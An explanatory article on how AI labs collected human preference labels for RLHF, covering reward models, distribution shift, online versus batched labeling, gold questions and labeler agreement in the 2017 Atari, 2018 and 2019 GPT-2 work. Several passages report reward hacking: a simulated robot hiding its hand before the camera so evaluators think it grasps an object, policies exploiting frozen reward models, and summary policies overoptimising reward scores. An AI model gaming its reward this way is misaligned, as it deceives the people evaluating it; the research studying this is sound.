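# Collecting human preference labels in batches: how AI labs organized the work

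## Comparison labels, reward models and when labels are collected

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgments of its outputs. Developers use it when nobody can write a formula for a good result, such as a faithful summary or a helpful answer. People compare outputs and pick the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the first model to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind applied the method to deep neural networks in 2017, using Atari games and simulated robots. OpenAI applied it to text in 2019 and 2020, and the release of ChatGPT at the end of 2022 made it widely known. AI models now make many of the judgments people used to make, but Lambert (2026) reports in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that leading labs still treat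 human preference data as a competitive advantage.

Most people who compare outputs are contractors, and they work far more slowly than a computer trains a model. A lab has to decide whether they label during training or at another time, and that choice affects how it hires, instructs and checks them.

### From one comparison to a trained policy

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) includes summaries by two of the paper's models of a Reddit post in which a 20-year-old asks for tips before a first date at the beach. In summary A, the writer is cycling to the beach tomorrow for his first ever date, is a bit nervous, and wants to know what to do and bring. In summary B, he is going to the beach with a girl he met a few days ago and asks the same thing. A labeler, a person paid to compare outputs, might read the post and pick A.

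The lab stores the post, both summaries and the choice as one record, called a comparison label. Formats differ a little between projects. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) also let people mark two video clips as equally good or impossible to compare. The database stored a tie as half a vote for each clip and left out the pairs people couldn't compare. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) showed four outputs at a time, because a labeler who has already read a long prompt can judge extra options with little extra effort. Both groups chose comparisons over grades because people had trouble giving consistent numerical scores. In every format, the record is complete once the labeler has answered, and a program can use it a minute or a year later.

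The next step turns a pile of such records into a reward model, which gives any output a single number. For text, developers usually take a language model and replace its last layer, the one that predicts the next word, with a layer that returns a score. They fit the scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

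Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two outputs. Lambert derives the formula by assuming that each output has a positive strength p and that A wins with probability p_A / (p_A + p_B). Writing each strength as e raised to the power r and dividing top and bottom by p_A gives the formula above. If summary A scores 1.2 and summary B scores 0.2, the difference is 1, and the predicted chance that a labeler picks A is 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 73%. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same 73%, since only the difference counts, as with chess ratings. A reward score therefore means nothing by itself until somebody fixes a zero point. Stiennon and colleagues did this by shifting the scores so that the human-written summaries in their dataset averaged zero.

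Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices probable. For each record the cross-entropy loss is

loss = −log P(chosen output preferred to rejected output)

and the computer lowers its average over all records. If the labeler did pick A, the loss in the example is about 0.31. Had the labeler picked B, to which the model gave only a 27% chance, it would be about 1.31, and the correction to the score difference would be some 2.7 times as strong. Surprising labels weigh heavily, and some of them are slips. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time. The 73% then becomes 71%, and no prediction can rise above 95%, however large the difference in scores.

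The same idea works with four options. The chance that the labeler picks a given output is e raised to that output's score, divided by the sum of e raised to each of the four scores. If one output scores 1.2 and the other three score 0.2, the labeler has a 48% chance of picking the higher-scoring one.

Giving each output a single score is a strong simplification because it assumes that preferences are never circular and that one ranking can serve everybody. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 textbook, gives a common counterexample, in which one user likes a detailed answer that another finds too long. The textbook therefore distinguishes labelers' mistakes from real ambiguity about which output is better, though the reward model receives both as conflicting records.

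The last step trains the policy, the model that writes the summaries. The policy produces a summary, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring summaries more likely. No person takes part in this loop. Ziegler and colleagues ran it for 2 million outputs per policy with at most 60,000 human labels, so the reward model had to substitute for human judgment almost all of the time.

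Developers usually subtract a KL penalty, β · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)), from the score. Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to output y for prompt x, π₀(y|x) is the probability under the model it started from, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is named for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It helps keep the policy close to its starting model, and so close to the kind of output that people have judged.

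### Why the timing matters

A reward model is most reliable on outputs like the ones people labeled, but training changes what the policy writes. At first, the policy's summaries are much like the labeled ones. After many updates, it may write longer summaries or use phrasing that no labeler saw, and the reward model still scores them. This difference between the labeled outputs and the current ones is called distribution shift.

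In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) describe how the reward model's score usually keeps rising during training while quality, as people judge it, stalls or falls. Stiennon and colleagues had measured this by training a range of policies against one early reward model, some lightly and some hard, and asking labelers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light training improved the summaries, but with harder training they were worse than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' choices.

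Collecting more labels on the starting model's outputs may not fix this. Ackermann and colleagues explain why mathematically. A reward model cannot match human judgment everywhere, so training selects the version with the smallest error on the outputs in the dataset. A different version would have a smaller error on the outputs the policy writes now, but training would not find it even with unlimited data from the starting model. This argument assumes that the reward model is imperfect. One that could represent human judgment exactly would, with unlimited data, also be right about the new outputs. No lab has such a reward model or unlimited data, and the unusual outputs that a trained policy favors hardly appear in a dataset of ordinary size.

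The KL penalty limits how far the policy's outputs shift from those the reward model was trained on, but it does so by limiting how much the policy can change, which also limits how much it can improve. The direct remedy is to have people label the current policy's outputs. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) distinguishes two effects of collecting labels. More labels can improve the reward model's fit to the outputs it trains on, and labeling outputs closer to the current policy's reduces the mismatch between those training outputs and what the policy now produces. The theory doesn't give a rule for how many labels a lab should collect for each purpose.

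New labels are slow and expensive to collect, so Ackermann and colleagues reweight the old ones. If the policy has become twice as likely to write each of the two outputs in a record, that record gets four times the weight when they refit the reward model. This beat the standard method in their tests on summaries and chatbot answers. However, it still relies on judgments of old outputs, and the estimate becomes noisy when a few records carry most of the weight. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes a wider move in research toward updating the reward model and the policy together, and its own method does this with fresh outputs from the policy.

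### Who waits for whom

In online labeling, people judge the current policy's outputs while it trains, and their labels update the reward model during the same run. Labeling and training can delay each other, because labelers need fresh outputs from the policy and training the policy requires an up-to-date reward model. When labels fell behind schedule, Ziegler and colleagues' software paused training until more came in. Online labeling keeps distribution shift small, but labelers must be available throughout the run.

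In single-batch labeling, labelers finish all their work before policy training starts. Training then runs without waiting for more labels, but the labelers never judge what the trained policy writes. Only the KL penalty and the reward model's ability to generalize protect against the failure described above.

Batched labeling alternates between labeling and training. People label a large batch, the lab trains a reward model on it and then a policy against that reward model, and the next batch contains outputs from the newer policy. The waits between labeling and training fall between rounds, so a contractor who takes three days to answer delays the schedule but doesn't interrupt a training run. During each round, the policy's outputs shift away from those the reward model was trained on, and the next batch reduces that shift. The lab can also keep the old labels and train each new reward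 model on everything collected so far.

Published names for these arrangements are inconsistent, and "offline" is the most confusing. Ziegler and colleagues (2019) use it for single-batch labeling, with every label on outputs of the original language model. Stiennon and colleagues (2020), several of them the same people, use it for batched labeling. A reader who applies the 2019 meaning to the 2020 paper will wrongly conclude that OpenAI collected all its summary comparisons before training any policy. Current theory uses the term differently again. In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), "offline" means that only a preference dataset collected in advance is available, and "online" means that more preferences can be collected adaptively, which would make batched labeling a form of online RLHF. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) calls the repeated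 cycle "iterated", although its experiments used a large reward model in place of human labelers. Lambert uses "on-policy" for preference labels on outputs from the current family of models, not necessarily the very latest version.

The 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues describes three processes that run asynchronously, meaning at the same time but each at its own pace: the policy acts, people compare clips of what it did, and the reward model is fitted to their answers. Labels arrived throughout training, so "asynchronously" does not mean that the labeling was finished beforehand. A test in which labels came only at the start gave poor results.

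### Guidelines, gold questions and agreement rates

Whenever labels are collected, they depend on what the labelers take "better" to mean. Labs explain this in labeling guidelines, which vary widely in length. The contractors in the 2017 experiments received one or two sentences per task. Stiennon and colleagues listed six qualities of a good summary (essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style), gave more weight to those near the top, and told labelers that they would learn the trade-offs through practice and feedback. A labeler comparing summaries of the beach post would know from this list that essence matters more than brevity, but would still have to decide whether the essence is that this is the writer's first date or that he has only just met the girl.

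A lab can check whether a labeler is applying the guidelines at all by mixing in gold questions, which are items with an agreed answer. These are harder to write for preferences than for photographs, where a question such as whether the picture contains a dog has a definite answer. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the answer to a gold question should be highly certain and that the item should look like the ordinary work.

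Certainty matters because it makes careless labelers easier to detect. Liu and colleagues multiply the score difference in the Bradley-Terry formula by an effort level between 0 and 1, so a labeler at zero effort picks at random. On a pair whose scores differ by 1, a labeler at full effort gives the expected answer 73% of the time and one at zero effort 50%, so the lab needs many such items to tell them apart. On a pair whose scores differ by 4, the figures are 98% and 50%, so it needs fewer. The second requirement guards against labelers who spot the test items and make an effort only on those.

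If a bonus depends on passing the test, labelers can adjust their effort to it, and Liu and colleagues prove that the benefit of adding gold questions then grows much more slowly than standard statistics would suggest. They also tried their questions on workers recruited through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies. The questions were a better guide to how people were behaving than the usual attention checks, which instruct the respondent to give a particular answer.

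Most comparisons have no agreed answer, and for those a lab can only ask whether people choose alike. The agreement rate is the share of items on which two people pick the same output. It means little without knowing who the people were and how many options they had. Ziegler and colleagues report that they themselves, the people who had designed the task, agreed about 60% of the time when choosing the best of four outputs. Two people picking at random would agree on 25% of such items, and on 50% if there were only two outputs. A simple correction takes this into account:

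corrected agreement = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

The result is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. For 60% agreement among four options, it is (0.60 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 0.47. For 60% between two options, it is (0.60 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 0.20. The same raw figure therefore represents more than twice as much agreement beyond chance in the four-way task. Results that look far apart can also be close after the correction. In the 2020 project, the researchers agreed with one another on 73% of two-way comparisons, which gives 0.46, almost the same as the 0.47 for the researchers in the 2019 project.

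The correction accounts for the number of options but not for the difficulty of the items. Stiennon and colleagues found that researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time when the same trained policy had written both summaries, and about 80% of the time when a person had written one of them. Agreement reached about 95% on comparisons they had discussed. A high rate also doesn't prove that labelers are judging the right thing, because two people who rely on the same shortcut will agree. Ziegler and colleagues suspected such a shortcut in their own project, where some labelers seemed to check whether a summary copied sentences from the source, which is a quick way to make sure that it is accurate.

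## Atari games and simulated robots in 2017: labels that arrive during training

In their 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues collected labels during training, but the work was less demanding than in earlier methods, where a trainer had to watch the program act and respond within a second or so.

### Trainers who watch every move

One of those methods was TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) had nine people train a program to play Tetris and nineteen train one to drive a simulated car up a hill. The trainer watched the screen and pressed "p" to approve of a move or "n" to disapprove. The program fitted a model to this feedback and chose the move with the highest predicted approval.

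A Tetris trainer could judge where a piece had landed only while the next one was falling. The car acted about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to judge single actions, so the program spread the feedback from each key press over the actions of the previous 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. Knox and Stone told some of the Tetris trainers to expect about 10 minutes of practice and 15 minutes of training. By the third game the programs cleared about 66 lines on average, and most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth because they didn't think they could improve the play. The programs could keep playing without them, using the models they had learned.

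In COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), each signal from the trainer adjusts the policy directly, without such a model. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested it on a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. One of the authors taught the robot five behaviors, such as following a ball, by sending +1, +4 or −1 from a Nintendo Wii controller. Training each behavior took less than two minutes.

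They designed COACH this way because people's feedback depends on how the learner has been behaving. In an online experiment, participants trained a virtual dog whose moves the researchers had programmed in advance. Every dog took the same mediocre route in the last round. Participants who had watched their dog behave badly until then gave its first step an average of 9.8 on a scale from −50 to 50. Those who had seen the mediocre route all along gave it an average of −18.3. Such feedback goes out of date as the learner improves, so it is poorly suited to storage. Comparison labels should have less of this problem, because the labeler judges one clip against another rather than against a memory of earlier behavior.

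Christiano and colleagues had a different objection to COACH and to a 2011 method by Pilarski and colleagues, which learn only during episodes in which a trainer gives feedback. This works for a two-minute lesson, but the Atari policies trained for 50 million steps, or about 930 hours of play at 15 steps per second. A trainer watching for eight hours every day would need nearly four months. The objection doesn't apply to TAMER, which, like their own method, learns a model of the feedback. They note only that TAMER's tasks were much simpler.

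### Three processes and a database

Christiano and colleagues stored people's comparisons in a database, so the policy could act, people could label, and the reward model could be trained, each at its own pace. If a labeler takes a break, the policy keeps training against the latest reward model, and the reward model's next update has fewer new comparisons to learn from.

The labelers saw very little of the policy's behavior. An Atari run used 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips, which cover at most 275,000 of the run's 50 million steps, or about 0.55%. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post accompanying the paper, describes a simulated robot that learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons. These took less than an hour of a person's time, while the policy accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience.

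With so few labels, it mattered which pairs people saw. The researchers trained three reward models on different random samples of the database, drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, and sent people the pairs on which the models disagreed most. Disagreement was a rough measure of how useful a label would be, and in some tasks this method worked less well than choosing pairs at random.

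The researchers also planned when to collect labels. In the Atari games, the first 500 comparisons came from an untrained policy that acted at random, as did a quarter of all comparisons in the robot tasks. The labeling rate then fell during training. For Atari, it was roughly proportional to 5 / (T + 5), where T is the number of steps so far in millions, so the rate would halve by 5 million steps and fall to a tenth by 45 million. The reward model needed many labels early to give the policy a sensible start, and some later because the policy reached situations that nobody had judged.

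The Atari reward model trained only on the latest 3,000 labels, so that new ones would carry enough weight. By the end of a run with 5,500 labels, the first 2,500 were no longer in use, even though the database made it possible to keep comparisons for later.

OpenAI's *Gathering human feedback* describes RL-Teacher, a public version of the system with separate components for the reward model, an example policy and a web page for labelers. The web page could run on a different computer from the training software.

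### The contractors' work and its price

The contractors knew nothing about the algorithm. Their general instruction was to choose the clip "in which better things happen" and to judge only what they saw in the clips. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the first priority was that its center should move to the right, and height was the tiebreaker. For the Atari game Pong, contractors were to favor getting the ball past the opponent's paddle and keeping it from getting past the player's own. Contractors played each game for five minutes before labeling it, because a clip of one or two seconds can confuse someone who has never played.

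Contractors signed up for shifts in a spreadsheet and started within 10 minutes of the listed time for the robots, or within 30 minutes for the games. Sometimes the server ran out of clips, and the instructions were to wait a minute and refresh the page. A late answer did far less harm than in TAMER or COACH, but people still had to be at work while the policy trained.

Contractors took 3 to 5 seconds on average to answer each query, and the reported total was between 30 minutes and 5 hours per experiment. At that speed, the 700 labels for a robot task take 35 to 58 minutes, which is within the reported range. The 5,500 labels for an Atari game take 4.6 hours at 3 seconds each and 7.6 hours at 5 seconds, so the 5-hour limit holds only if contractors averaged close to 3 seconds.

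*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* also compared the cost of labor with the cost of computing. It counted 5,000 labels as 5 hours of work, or about $36 at the US minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. It estimated computing at $25, since a suitable machine rented for about $700 a month and training took about a day. The labeling speed is optimistic. A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), assumed 750 labels an hour for clips of the same length. At that speed, 5,000 labels take 6.7 hours and cost $48.

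Either way, labor and computing cost similar amounts, and the authors concluded that reducing the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns. Their estimate leaves out the time contractors spent waiting for clips and learning the games, and the time staff spent organizing the shifts. It also uses the minimum wage, which may not be what the contractors earned.

### Results from single runs

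Atari games and standard robot simulations have a built-in score, which the researchers call the true reward. They hid it from the policy, even blacking out the score on the game screen, and used it to measure the results. For comparison, they trained some policies directly on the true reward and others on synthetic labels from a program that always picked the clip with the higher true reward.

Policies trained with 700 human labels performed nearly as well as policies trained on the true reward in all eight robot tasks. Depending on the task, human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient. They did better than synthetic labels on Ant, a four-legged robot, apparently because contractors were instructed in the guidelines to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

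The seven Atari games were harder. In most of them, 5,500 human labels worked about as well as 5,500 synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 3,300 synthetic ones. In Qbert, the policy trained on human labels never got past the first level, and the researchers suspect that short clips of that game are confusing. Human labels worked clearly better than synthetic ones in the racing game Enduro. A policy that explores at random seldom passes another car, so it rarely earns points to learn from, but the contractors tended to reward any progress toward passing.

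An important weakness of these comparisons is that each curve for human labels shows a single run, while each curve for synthetic labels is an average over five runs in the robot tasks or three in the games. Reinforcement learning can give very different results when the same program runs twice. Rahtz (2018), in *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, rebuilt the system and found that settings which had seemed to work on a simple task, moving a dot to the center of a square, succeeded in only one of three repeat runs. The difference between human and synthetic labels in any one game could therefore be luck. The broad result that human labels were usable in most of 15 tasks is much less likely to be luck.

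Two more runs per game would have cost about $72 in labor by the authors' estimate, so money is unlikely to explain the single runs. Time may have been scarcer. One author labeled two of the robot tasks, Reacher and Cheetah, because of time constraints.

Christiano and colleagues suggest three reasons why human labels often did less well than synthetic ones in the games. People made mistakes, different contractors labeling the same run were inconsistent with one another, and contractors worked at uneven rates. Uneven rates are a problem specific to online labeling. If a contractor answers 1,000 comparisons in one afternoon and none the next day, the labels mostly describe how the policy behaved that afternoon, and the reward model has little data on its later behavior. Christiano and colleagues attribute the Hopper policy's uneven progress to one contractor departing from the usual labeling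 schedule. They didn't measure how much each of the three reasons contributed elsewhere.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" suggests that better arrangements for outsourcing labels could help with inconsistency between contractors and the uneven rates at which they label. Batching doesn't resolve disagreement between contractors, but it is a simpler way to remove the problem of uneven rates. When all the clips in a batch come from saved versions of the policy, the timing of a contractor's labels doesn't affect the data.

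### Labels collected only at the start

The same paper contains the best-known early evidence against collecting every label in advance. The researchers removed parts of their method one at a time to see what each contributed, and in one version they collected all the labels at the beginning of training. These tests used synthetic labels, so human error and contractors' schedules did not affect the results.

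The policies did poorly. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it kept up extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of moves. The authors attribute this to distribution shift, which left the reward model capturing only part of the true reward. An untrained Pong player loses most points, so the early clips presumably showed few points being won. The authors conclude that human feedback in general "needs to be intertwined with RL learning rather than provided statically". Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), in *Learning through human feedback*, add that a reward model can overestimate the reward in situations on which it has had no feedback, which draws the policy toward them.

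This is good evidence against single-batch labeling for a policy that starts untrained. All the labels described random behavior, and the policy had to move far from it to do anything useful. A language model writes readable text before the first label arrives, so people's judgments of its early outputs apply to much more of what it will write later. The KL penalty described earlier can also keep it near those outputs, but keeping a Pong player near random play would prevent it from learning to play well.

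The test compared labels collected all at the start with labels collected throughout training. It did not include batched labeling, in which people might label, say, five large batches from successive policies. Such batches would also alternate with training, but less often. The paper did show that a policy can train on a reward model's scores while people judge under 1% of what it does, and that contractors with brief guidelines can supply the labels. Batched labeling depends on both. The paper did not establish how old labels can be before they stop being useful.

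Fresh labels help only with faults that people can see. OpenAI's post describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the object and the camera. The robot only appeared to be holding the object, but the evaluators approved. The researchers solved this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

### Small batches in the Atari follow-up

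Human labels arrived less continuously in the 2018 work by Ibarz and colleagues. Training ran for 500 rounds of 100,000 steps, and the reward model stayed fixed within each round. The full schedule had 6,800 labels, with 500 collected at the start and the rest spread over the rounds at a falling rate. Synthetic labels arrived after every round, but contractors labeled only about every six hours, or every 12 rounds. By these figures, a full run lasted about ten days and had about 40 labeling sessions after the first, averaging 150 labels each. At 750 labels an hour, an average session took 12 minutes. This was close to batched labeling, though the batches were small and policy training continued within the same run.

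Human labels gave results similar to synthetic ones in most of the nine games. They did better in Beamrider and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. The paper attributes the poor results mainly to what the contractors valued. In Pong and Breakout they prioritized hitting the ball over scoring, so the policy sometimes learned to drop the ball to get an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalized deaths, which the game's score does not, and the policy became passive.

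Contractors also gave the wrong answer in 5% to 10% of comparisons. When the researchers added errors to synthetic labels at those rates, the effect was minor in most games but serious in Montezuma's Revenge. In this analysis, they did not attribute any harm to the six-hour delay, but its effect would be hard to detect because the human and synthetic labels differed in both timing and content, and the human results again came from single runs.

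Ibarz and colleagues saved labeling time by also using demonstrations, which they could collect entirely before training. An expert game tester recorded three to nine episodes of each game, and every experiment on that game used the same recordings. The policy first learned to imitate them. In some experiments, a program also paired early clips of the policy with clips of the expert and labeled the expert's as better, which added 1,000 labels to the full schedule without further human work. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. In Breakout, however, the automatic labels made the policy play worse because the expert had missed the best strategy.

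The most useful test of reuse in "Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari" (2018) took the reward model from a successful run, froze it and trained a new policy on it from scratch. This reward model had learned from labels collected throughout training, unlike the one in the 2017 test. The new policy still did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, because it found behavior that the reward model scored highly but that lowered the real game score. During online labeling, people could mark such behavior down as soon as it became common. The paper reports persistent exploitation of the reward model only in runs where the model was frozen.

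*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) suggests one reason why a reward model that worked for one policy can fail for the next. Its experiment used synthetic labels and HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, and varied how long the first policy trained between rounds of labeling while keeping the number of comparisons the same. Longer training improved the first policy but worsened new policies trained on the frozen reward model. With the longest training, most of the labeled clips showed good running, and few showed how a robot gets from bad running to good. A new policy starts out running badly, where such a reward model gives it little guidance. This explanation is a hypothesis, and the same pattern did not appear in simpler environments. If it is right, a lab that wants to train new policies from scratch should keep its early labels, including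 those on poor behavior, which the 2017 Atari setup threw away.

Static labels may also be workable if the labeled behavior is varied. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin (2023) proposes choosing comparisons from a fixed collection of recorded behavior and then training the policy on the same collection, without generating new behavior. But Shin also found that on many standard test tasks a policy did well even with a trivial reward function, so a good result on one of those tasks is little evidence that the labels helped.

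## GPT-2 in 2019: live labeling through a vendor and the case for batches

When Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to text, they first had people label while the policy trained, as in the Atari experiments. For summaries, this online labeling scored better than collecting every label in advance. They still decided that online labeling was more trouble than it was worth and proposed using batches in future work.

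The policy was a version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had trained to predict the next word of web text. In two of its four tasks, the style tasks, it read a few lines from a book and added about a sentence, which had to be happy in one task and vividly descriptive in the other. In the other two, it summarized either news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail or Reddit posts. The Reddit task is called TL;DR ("too long; didn't read"), after the label users put before a summary of their own post. For the style tasks, 5,000 labels were enough. The main summary models used 60,000 each, about 11 times as many as were used for an Atari game in 2017.

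OpenAI got its labelers through Scale AI, a data-labeling company. Scale AI was already labeling millions of text and image items a day, but it described OpenAI's job as a new challenge because the tasks were subjective and the answers had to come back very quickly (Scale AI, 2019).

### A training run that waits for its labels

The training software sent each query to Scale through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. A request contained the source text and four outputs, and the reply was a number from 0 to 3 identifying the output the labeler had picked. Labelers learned the task from a few lines of instructions and 50 to 100 comparisons that the authors had labeled.

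A formula set the number of labels the run needed at each point:

l(n) = N₀ + (N − N₀) · (1 − (1 − n/T)²)

In this formula, n is the number of outputs the policy has written so far, T is the total it will write in the run (2 million), N₀ is the number of labels collected before training starts, and N is the number collected by the end. Suppose N₀ is 10,000 and N is 60,000. Halfway through, n/T is 0.5, so the last bracket is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and l(n) is 10,000 + 50,000 × 0.75 = 47,500. The first half of the run needs 37,500 new labels and the second half needs 12,500. The rate starts at one new label for every 20 outputs, drops to one for every 40 by the halfway point, and reaches zero at the end. If N₀ equals N, l(n) stays constant because all the labels are collected before training, which is single-batch labeling.

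Before each new output, the software checked whether it had l(n) labels, and it paused training if it had fewer. It also sent Scale more requests whenever the total sent was below l(n) + 1,000. At the halfway point in the example, Scale would have received at least 48,500 requests. The extra 1,000 requests kept labelers busy at all times, but meant that some answers were about a slightly older policy.

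The software trained the reward model once before the policy started training and 19 more times during the run, at equal intervals of labels. In the example, that is roughly every 2,500 labels. The first replacement would arrive after about 51,000 outputs. If the last came at 57,500 labels, it would arrive after about 1.55 million outputs, leaving the reward model unchanged for the final 22% of the run. Each training started from the original language model with a new scoring layer and made one pass through every label collected so far, whereas the Atari system discarded some.

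The 60,000 labels covered fewer than 60,000 different queries, because the software sent 5% of queries to five labelers each to measure agreement. If that share held throughout, there were about 50,000 queries. Some of them also measured progress by showing two outputs from the original GPT-2 alongside two from the current policy, and the answers then became training data.

### Quality control with half an hour to answer

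Labels typically came back about 30 minutes after the policy wrote the outputs, according to *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019), OpenAI's post accompanying the paper. Scale AI's *How to Label 1M Data Points/Week* puts the required volume at about 5,000 labels an hour. Scale didn't have time for labelers to check one another's work, so it relied on gold questions and automated much of the process.

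Scale first taught the task to a small group of trusted labelers, who answered many items generated by the original GPT-2. When several of them agreed on an item, Scale kept it as a gold question. Freelancers then received the gold questions mixed in with OpenAI's real queries. A program estimated each freelancer's reliability from the answers and varied the share of gold questions depending partly on its confidence in that person. Scale removed freelancers who did badly. It also sometimes compared labels with a few that the authors had made.

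This took time, and training continued in the meantime. By the time Scale identified a poor worker, the reward model might already have trained on some of that person's labels. Deleting those labels before the next retraining would repair the reward model, but the policy would already have trained against the faulty one.

The gold questions also became easier to recognize. At first, the original GPT-2 wrote both the gold questions and the real queries, so a freelancer couldn't tell them apart. As the policy changed, its outputs began to look different from the gold questions. Liu and colleagues' second requirement, that gold questions resemble the ordinary work, is meant to prevent this. Because the right answer was whatever the trusted labelers agreed on, the test could catch random clicking but not a shortcut that the trusted labelers also took.

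The label counts leave out the extra labor that checking required. Freelancers spent time on gold questions, and Scale discarded the work of those who failed. In a short run, this extra labor could easily exceed the labor behind the labels OpenAI used. It was modest in the longer runs, and a vendor can spread it over several tasks once it has found reliable people.

An earlier version of the system asked for ratings from 1 to 10, which were even harder to check. Two good labelers might use the scale differently. When most ratings were 7 or 8, a labeler could pass the filter with a simple strategy, such as always giving one of those numbers. Ratings also drifted during training as labelers got used to the policy's changing outputs.

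After the data collection, two of the authors labeled a sample of 100 queries that five Scale labelers had each answered. All the outputs came from the original GPT-2. The table shows the agreement rate on the best of four outputs.

| Who chose | Sentiment | TL;DR summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two people picking at random | 25% | 25% |
| Two Scale labelers | 38% ± 2 | 46% ± 2 |
| An author and a Scale labeler | 44% ± 5 | 38% ± 5 |
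| Two authors | 62% ± 5 | 61% ± 5 |

The main text of the paper gives 38% and 46% as the authors' agreement with Scale's labelers, but the table, from the paper's appendix, lists these figures as agreement between pairs of labelers. The table is more reliable because it includes every pairing with a margin of error. Corrected for chance, agreement on sentiment is about 0.49 between two authors and 0.17 between two labelers.

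If labelers were applying the authors' criteria carelessly, an author and a labeler should agree more often than two labelers do, because only one of the pair is careless. The sentiment column fits this, with author and labeler agreeing on 44% of queries and two labelers on 38%. For summaries, however, labelers agreed with one another on 46% of queries and with an author on 38%, so they may have shared a criterion that the authors didn't hold. The margins of error are wide enough that this reversal could be chance, but the summaries themselves also suggest that the labelers shared a different criterion.

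OpenAI was still a Scale customer in 2025. According to Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025), OpenAI was ending the relationship because it needed more data expertise than Scale could provide.

### Online labels against a single batch

In the style tasks, collecting labels online rather than in a single batch made no clear difference. Three labelers compared the policies' continuations of each of 1,024 book excerpts, and the majority vote decided the winner. A policy trained on 5,000 single-batch labels won 50% of the excerpts on sentiment and 48% on descriptiveness against one trained on 5,000 online labels. It did nearly as well against a policy trained on 20,000 single-batch labels, winning 48% and 47%.

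These tasks probably needed few labels because GPT-2 could already do most of what they required. Ziegler and colleagues point to earlier research in which a trained language model learned to classify sentiment from very few examples. The software also adjusted the KL penalty to hold the policy at a set distance from the original model, which limited distribution shift.

The timing of label collection appeared to matter for summaries. With 60,000 labels each, the online policy beat the single-batch policy on 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles in the paper's table of human evaluations, though the introduction gives 71% for the Reddit posts. The online policy had a clear lead by either figure. When the authors read the single-batch policy's summaries, they often found them inaccurate.

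It is harder to tell how much of the lead came from timing. Results vary from run to run, and human labels made repeat runs expensive. In the same table, the policy with 60,000 online labels won only 40% of Reddit posts against one with 30,000. Extra labels shouldn't make a policy worse, so this 10-point shortfall from an even split is probably noise, and noise of that size could account for much of a 14-point lead. The lead appears on both datasets, though, so luck is less likely to explain all of it.

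ROUGE automatically counts how many words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person. The online policy led by 28.7 to 25.6 on news articles but only by 11.2 to 11.1 on Reddit posts, and the researchers warn that even the lead on news may be largely noise.

The comparison also left out the main advantage of single-batch labeling, which is that collecting labels in advance allows slower, more careful checking. The researchers had expected online labeling to be crucial, so Scale collected the single-batch labels under the same fast turnaround. The single-batch policy therefore had labels on older outputs without the extra checking.

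### How labelers came to reward copied sentences

The policies trained on 60,000 online labels summarized mostly by copying, taking whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. The copying was selective. The Reddit policy opened with the post's first three words 28.3% of the time, but only 0.2% of the time when the post began with a word like "hi" or "okay".

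The instructions, which didn't mention copying, partly explain this. A good summary was useful, made sense on its own and stated the important points accurately, and a bad one included information that wasn't in the text. For news articles, the instructions also ruled out quotations that didn't appear word for word in the source.

Suppose GPT-2 writes four summaries of a post, three in its own words and one that repeats a sentence from the post. Before training, its summaries were accurate in only 6 of 30 cases by the authors' count, so the copied one may be the only one without a mistake. If the labeler picks it, the reward model learns to score copied sentences higher, the policy copies more often, and the next queries contain more copies for labelers to pick.

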